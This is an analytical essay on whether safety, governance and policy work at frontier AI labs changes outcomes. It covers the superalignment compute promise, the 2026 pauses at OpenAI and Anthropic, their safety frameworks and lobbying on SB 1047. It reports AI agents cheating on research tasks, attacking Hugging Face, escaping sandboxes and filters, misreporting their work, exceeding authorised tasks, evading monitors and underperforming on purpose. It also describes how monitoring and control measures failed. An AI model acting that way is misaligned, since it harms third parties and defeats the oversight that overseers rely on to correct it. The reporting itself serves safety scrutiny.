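The institute's researchers are more concerned about false confidence than about speed. Suppose a lab asks its AI to help show that the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, its training will have taught it to produce research people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred reassuring results may be much weaker evidence than they seem. In most sciences,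 later experiments expose such errors, but here the lab might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

Agents have already cheated, though in ways that people could catch. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent might.

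A safety researcher who builds such agents is automating AI research, which is what some critics most want to prevent. How much this speeds up the lab depends on what its other staff are doing. A lab that already uses its models to develop their successors gains little from one more program that trains a small model and checks its score, but it would gain more from a new way to make agents good at research in general. The agents' success also makes some safety jobs less valuable than they were in 2023. If an agent costing about $4 an hour can find a way to reduce sycophancy on a known test, another person doing the same work removes little risk. Labs still need people to find failures that nobody has a test for, and to judge whether good scores mean a model is safe.

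## Whether labs act on what their safety researchers find

Safety researchers depend on their lab for computing power and on its managers to act when the results are bad. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, so there is now more evidence about whether managers will act than when 80,000 Hours and Remmelt Ellen first disagreed.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

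OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of the total as the company got more chips. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the 20% would become 2%, which is less than Buck Shlegeris sometimes imagined in his scenario of ten safety-focused employees inside a lab.

OpenAI apparently didn't keep even this promise. In May 2024 Fortune cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work as saying that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never got close to the promised 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

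Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike had just quit, but their accounts agree, so an applicant has reason to discount a public pledge of resources that no outsider can check. The team still did useful work with what it had, as Rohin Shah would expect. In December 2023 it published a method for studying how a strong model learns from a weaker teacher, the problem Anthropic gave to its nine copies of Claude in 2026.

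### What share safety gets now

There are few good figures on what share of a lab's resources goes to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. He gave no number, and he was counting work to inform the public as well as research.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best count of research papers, though it is now old. It found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Few or none dealt with deliberately misaligned test models, such as Evan Hubinger's deceptive Claude, or with the dangers of many AI agents interacting. Delaney, Guest and Williams didn't expect the companies' incentives to fill these gaps. An example of the second danger came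 two years later, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades the labs in its *AI Safety Index*. In 2025 it gave no company a grade above D for planning against existential risk. The grade covers the labs' plans, so it doesn't show how much they spend.

OpenAI has published one figure for compute, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that its new system for monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run those models. This differs from the 20% in the superalignment promise because it is a share of the monitored models' compute. If those models used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring them would take 2% of the total. The monitoring also guards current models, which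 is separate from research into aligning smarter ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety that August, but did not say how much.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and compliance teams in the autumn, and more than 100 others were on their way by the end of November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* put the number who had already moved at over 100.

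By either count, the transfers do more for safety than hiring the same number of people from outside would, because they also take people away from capabilities work. But they make an outside applicant more replaceable, because a lab that can fill a hundred safety and security posts from its own engineering teams has less need of another good engineer who cares about risk. It may still need people who can think of dangers its engineers wouldn't look for.

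### Pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, it isolated its test environments more tightly and extended its monitoring to more of its training.

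OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because early test results suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The halt in the research clusters was clearly a response to the attack. The two-week pause could have been a response to the attack or the test results, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the test results alone would have led to the pause.

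OpenAI probably didn't need better research to prevent the July attack. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The models were running without those safeguards because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain the models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If safety staff had asked for the safeguards in internal tests before July, they hadn't got them. After the attack, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools.

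OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing power for investigating the hack alone cost $4 million to $15 million. Safety research also had to wait for secure environments, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first.

The slowdown did not last long. OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold beyond the two weeks, then restarted it on August 28 under stricter requirements. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was working on a more capable successor before releasing Astra. Critics who think every new model brings the danger closer will see a delay of a few weeks, while defenders can point out that the run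 resumed with protections it would otherwise have lacked.

Anthropic at first suggested that it didn't need a pause like this, claiming that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Yet it had already announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies attributed part of the problem to such environments, because a model trained in them can learn to earn its reward by cheating.

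Anthropic's own staff found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, but only after the damage was done. The company announced them nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and the scandal may have prompted the pauses as much as the staff's findings did. It is unclear how much the pauses hurt Anthropic. Halting the evaluations also had a downside for safety, since evaluations are one of the ways a lab learns how dangerous its models have become.

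### The September pause and its terms

On September 20 an agent in training at OpenAI found a way around the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had said that staff should pause any activity that seemed to cross a critical security boundary if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Unless somebody wrongly cleared the alert or gave it a lower priority, staff took much longer than the 30 minutes allowed.

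OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the company's second pause in three months, and the headline linked it to other embarrassing disclosures. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on October 1, which OpenAI counted as 11 days after the pause began. By that count, the pause began on the day of the escape, five days before the public heard about it. This is better evidence than the August pause that a warning from a lab's own safety systems can stop its most important work, even if the summer's publicity had made managers more willing to listen.

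Before it resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. After Hugging Face, OpenAI had left a few connections open for services such as logging and identity checks. It said the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". The stricter requirements of August had therefore left serious holes, and OpenAI had restarted its largest run without closing them.

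OpenAI patched the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access. Business Standard reported that OpenAI would keep the models offline until it felt it had adequate safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI announced these measures on October 23, three weeks after training resumed.

In a pilot earlier in 2026, two outside groups, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research, partially reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

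### Two releases and the tests behind them

OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own test results, although the model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7 the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had made such a commitment over hacking risks before.

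Further tests supported the decision. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. By September 1, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI had confirmed the "Critical" rating and judged its safeguards good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

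According to a late-September summary in Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI's results alone would suggest that a short delay had produced a much safer model, but the institute tested different situations, so both results can be right. A lab may act promptly on the failures its researchers have measured and still release a model with other, unmeasured failures.

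The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best example of alignment research changing a lab's plans. OpenAI meant to release it in October, but on September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it because of internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

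GPT-6.1 had improved in another way by becoming less likely to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. Someone had to measure both and persuade the company that keeping the model within its limits mattered more, and OpenAI's safety team apparently did.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time, just before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5. The lost revenue is unknown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, so the company gave up a release but kept most of its work.

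Outside pressure may have contributed here too. OpenAI's training was still paused after the escape, the Senate was preparing a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Customers also have little use for an agent that misreports its work. The episode therefore leaves open whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved if only its safety team was worried about it.

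### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November until January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment first. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or reasonable suspicion of one, had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

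According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic used the pause to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended general release of new ones. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

If the next model arrives six weeks later, the delay could reduce risk by a large amount compared with one person's job. At the invented rate of 2 percentage points of risk for each lost year, a six-week delay removes about 0.2 points. The average safety researcher in that example removed 0.002 points, so a researcher who was responsible for 1% of the decision would have reduced risk about as much through it as through the rest of the job. This assumes that competitors don't use the six weeks to get ahead,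 and that the delay postpones dangerous systems everywhere, which one lab can't guarantee.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic gave up by delaying its next generation of models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on October 26, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and said the reason was to protect the model's weights from theft. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the company kept releasing products while it postponed the next generation, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9.

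The same post quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months over competitors, who kept working. This may have been a bigger sacrifice, though the estimate of the lost lead is his own.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. METR staff may be able to check some of this, because Anthropic agreed in October to give them access similar to an employee's.

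It is unclear how much influence the company's safety researchers had on the delay. The concern about stolen weights suggests that security staff had some influence, and Amodei had argued since September that capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. He still considers a full halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so a researcher whose findings supported a halt would have to persuade him to do more than postpone a start date.

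### Warnings about new model designs

Decisions to postpone a training run or a release are easier to see than decisions about how to build the next model. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can check this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Some researchers fear that new designs will be more capable but hide more of this reasoning.

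Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang raised that concern as safety researchers at OpenAI. The company fired them in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carried The Wall Street Journal's account, reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three replied that they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

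OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the three that keeping frontier models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They did not publicly rule out the designs that worried the three. These designs are among the company's most closely guarded secrets, and even METR's agreement with Anthropic excludes information about model architectures. If a lab rejected a dangerous design on a safety researcher's advice, or used one despite such advice, outsiders might not find out until long afterwards. The public record could therefore understate both how much influence safety researchers have and how often managers overrule them.

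## Writing and enforcing a lab's own safety rules

Labs publish safety frameworks that set out in advance what they will do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. A manager who has promised in writing to hold such a model back should find it harder to release it when a competitor is ahead. People in internal governance jobs draft these promises and check whether the company keeps them.

They work out with researchers which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and at what level a capability calls for extra protection. They commission tests and weigh the results before advising on a release. They also write the system card, the safety report that a lab publishes with a new model. David Robinson, who spent more than three years at OpenAI, helped draft the company's framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Financial Express.

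Small changes in a safety policy's wording can affect when its rules apply. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress, which readers could also take to mean AI that doubles researchers' productivity. In April, the company settled on the first meaning (Anthropic, 2026). Because progress also depends on chips, researchers' productivity would probably double earlier, so a model would cross the threshold later under the meaning Anthropic chose. The company says the edit did not significantly change the policy.

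### From a test result to a safeguard

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff look for measurable capabilities that could plausibly cause harm on that scale and would allow damage nobody could have done with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three areas met these conditions and set two thresholds for each.

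| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
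| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI tests models against these thresholds during development and before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. A board committee oversees leadership's decision.

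If tests show that a model has reached "High" in hacking, OpenAI must secure the model during development and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It must also add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. At "Critical", OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough at that level, it is supposed to "halt further development".

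The staff who wrote this version warned that a model able to get around its sandbox or its monitors could undermine OpenAI's ability to deal with every other risk. Fifteen months later, agents taking a hacking test escaped and attacked Hugging Face. At the "High" level, OpenAI had required safeguards against a misbehaving model only for large-scale internal deployment, and it isn't obvious that a test counts as deployment. Somebody who noticed that gap and persuaded the company to close it might have prevented the attack, which would have been worth more than most safety research. But the staff who wrote the warning evidently didn't get the company to act on it in time.

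### How the frameworks spread

A person who writes rules at one lab may also influence the rules at others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind later adopted its Frontier Safety Framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its policy.

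In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which each company's precautions push competitors to match them. The order of events fits this claim but doesn't prove it, because governments were also asking for such documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Some of the later frameworks would probably exist even if Anthropic had never written one.

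There is better evidence that labs copy particular ideas. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy. In another, it says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. These footnotes show that rule-writers were borrowing from one another in 2025, but not that OpenAI would have had no framework without Anthropic.

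Anthropic and GovAI both say that the frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says these laws require developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Someone who takes a rule-writing job is therefore more replaceable than in 2023, since a lab covered by such a law needs somebody to write a framework whether or not it cares about the risk. A careful hire can still make the framework stricter than it would otherwise be.

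By Anthropic's own account, its policy also led engineers to build a specific safeguard. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter ones for more capable models. To meet the third level, Anthropic developed programs that check what users ask and what Claude answers, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began applying that level in May 2025, and says some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons.

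The same month, Anthropic narrowed the rule. Third-level security had not been required to stop highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. An amended footnote extended this exception to any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it reduced the protection required against employees, who may have better access to a model's weights than any outside hacker.

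Governance staff can also find a lab's own breaches. Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It published the lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. It also extended the time allowed between rounds of tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work.

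### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original policy's promise to pause training mattered more than any deadline. Its system of safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to temporarily stop training stronger models if its scaling outran its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

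Anthropic dropped that requirement in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks from its models and how far its safeguards fall short of those recommendations. Some reports will need outside review, though Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require it.

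Anthropic's explanation is partly that its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

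The same difficulty arose over AI research. That February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating research, but admitted that the decision relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Staff responded to an unclear result by doing more than the threshold strictly required.

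Anthropic's other reasons concern the world outside the company. It had hoped that governments would act once models became visibly dangerous, but found them more interested in competitiveness and growth. It also thought that a company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher levels in a way it could easily meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

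Competition was also a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was difficult to keep for these reasons, but it would have mattered in the same circumstances. If one company couldn't build the safeguards its most dangerous models would need, the old policy would have required it to stop before building those models. Anthropic says it met the third level at reasonable cost and chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, which means it withdrew the promise before keeping it became very expensive.

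*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, defends the change. It points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to those commitments.

Commenters on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what developers' promises to delay models had meant. An earlier piece on these commitments had said that developers would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready. One commenter thought it would be strange to read this as a promise to delay only if everybody else did. But the earlier piece had also raised the concern that voluntary rules might restrain only the responsible developers.

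If the post is right, Anthropic never made the firm promise that many people thought it had. That helps Anthropic against the charge of breaking its word, but it weakens the case for rule-writing jobs, because a commitment that managers can remove when competition gets harder does little when people most need it.

Later revisions went partly the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company also said it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it postponed training its next model, though no rule required it to. A lab's leaders can evidently slow down without a written promise, but outsiders can't count on them to do it again.

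### What "Critical" required of OpenAI

OpenAI's framework still required it to halt development at the "Critical" level when the company had to decide what to do about its Astra model. On the night of August 6, 2026, staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking, as the company announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the activities that failed to meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

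By August 18 OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated back to 2023. A company has good reasons to improve old rules as the danger they describe gets close, but by then it also knows which of its models the new wording will affect.

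Before OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating on September 1, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Experts also saw Astra go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

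OpenAI's announcement of the rating described Astra's safeguards at length but didn't mention the instruction to halt. On a strict reading, the instruction applies only once a model has reached "Critical", and by the day OpenAI said Astra had reached it, the company also considered the safeguards good enough. On a more cautious reading, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's development on August 6 until it had specified the standard. The company did something in between. A rule-writer who wanted the cautious reading to prevail would have needed to say in 2025 what happens when a model only might have reached "Critical".

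The rating affected who could use Astra and for what. OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It planned to extend that access to others who defend computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everybody else got a version with more safeguards, which could interrupt legitimate tasks by mistake. If a monitor flags a task, ChatGPT users may have to review the action before it continues. The task stops for developers who connect their own software to the model. OpenAI accepted this inconvenience for its customers, as well as what it called a significant computing cost for monitoring.

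Astra fits less well with another of the framework's provisions, which lists the ability to undermine safeguards as something to watch for. If a model rated "High" or "Critical" has this ability, the framework suggests requiring safeguards that hold up against it. At launch, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When told to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. It could also do badly on a test on purpose without the monitors noticing.

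OpenAI answered that it had mostly seen this when it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This evidence suggests that Astra will seldom try to evade the monitors, but it doesn't show that they would catch it if it did, which a company following the framework's suggestion would also want to know. Still, outsiders can make this criticism only because somebody at OpenAI measured the problem and published it in a safety report.

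### Safety cases

Under a threshold-based framework, a lab adds safeguards after tests suggest that a model is dangerous. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that point towards a different approach, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

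Safety cases could help with the unclear results that troubled Anthropic. If a test can't establish whether a model is dangerous, a lab using thresholds may decide the model hasn't crossed them. A lab that needs a convincing safety case before a frontier training run would have to find better evidence or wait. Governance staff would have more influence, because the run couldn't start until they were satisfied.

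OpenAI did not promise to go that far. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. It acknowledges that this slows releases. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, which leaves open how often anyone outside the teams building a model has to agree.

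### Robinson's case against the culture

Robinson explained why he left in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He had led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch, so he knew better than most people what a governance employee at OpenAI could achieve.

Robinson wrote that his colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson thinks this is too dangerous for systems that might cause irreversible harm.

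Robinson wanted people to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He wanted AI companies to bring in people who already know how to work as nuclear plant staff do, planning slowly and relying on several layers of backup so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to ensure that significantly more capable models will make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them.

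Robinson's argument seriously challenges the case for rule-writing jobs, because even a well-written rule works only if people have the time and habits to follow it. The escape on September 20 fits his account, since staff apparently took far longer to stop that run than OpenAI's own rule allowed. But nuclear plants also have written rules, and a company that wants new employees to learn careful habits has to put those habits into procedures. His argument is a better reason to change how the whole company works than to give up on rules.

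According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for such a change, but the company's pace made this nearly impossible. A more senior person, or one at a slower company, might have had a better chance. But he had spent three years there and worked on both the framework and the launch reports, so a new recruit to a similar job shouldn't expect to do better.

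OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". A spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. This is a fair response to the charge that OpenAI never slows down, since it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week because of its own tests. The reply is less convincing on the complaint about trial and error, because most of the improvements followed an escape or an attack.

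Robinson's departure added to a high turnover among the people who apply OpenAI's rules. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* noted that the company's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had already left. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of the Preparedness team in 2025, after less than a year, and became an intern on a healthcare project at the company. The framework's thresholds are vague, so applying them depends heavily on individual judgement, and with each departure OpenAI loses some knowledge of why it chose them.

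## Lobbying and public policy work for a lab

Public policy staff have to persuade governments, usually of something the company already wants, whereas the people who write a lab's safety rules have to persuade their own managers. Policy staff do several kinds of work, and one person may do all of them. Policy researchers study what AI is likely to do to the world and which rules might help. Technical advisers explain to officials how models work and what a proposed rule would require in practice. Lobbyists ask lawmakers to pass, change or reject a particular bill.

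Good research or technical advice can help a government even if the lab that paid for it has poor motives. A lobbyist, however, argues for the company's position, so if that position is harmful, a more skilled lobbyist does more harm.

80,000 Hours guessed that many top labs would lobby to reduce existential risk, and Remmelt Ellen replied that they would lobby against restrictions. Both claims were mainly predictions. In the discussion under *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen added that if labs did support rules, the rules might apply only to some hypothetical future or burden small competitors who couldn't afford to comply. Labs have since taken public positions on several important bills, so we can check whether they tried to strengthen or weaken duties relevant to catastrophic risk, such as publishing a safety plan or accepting an outside audit.

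### What Anthropic asked California to change

The best-documented case is SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes and be able to turn their models off. By the summer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would also have required outside audits from 2028 and created a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

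On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it didn't support the bill but would if lawmakers made all the changes it wanted. It agreed that developers should have safety plans and be honest about them, and wrote that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks on their own. It mainly objected to letting the state judge the plans and sue over them before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that officials who had never built such a model might require the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the company's own scaling policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it.

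A month later, lawmakers had accepted many of these changes and rejected many others. The table compares some of the requests with what Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill.

| Part of the bill | What Anthropic wanted in July | What happened by August 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits before any harm | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements, or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
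| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Courts should consider how good the developer's plan was | Accepted |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 15 days instead of 72 hours | Anthropic still considered the deadline too short |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Only for employees, and only about false statements or breaches of the plan | Anthropic still considered it too broad |
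| Identity checks on big buyers of cloud computing | Remove them | Still in the bill |

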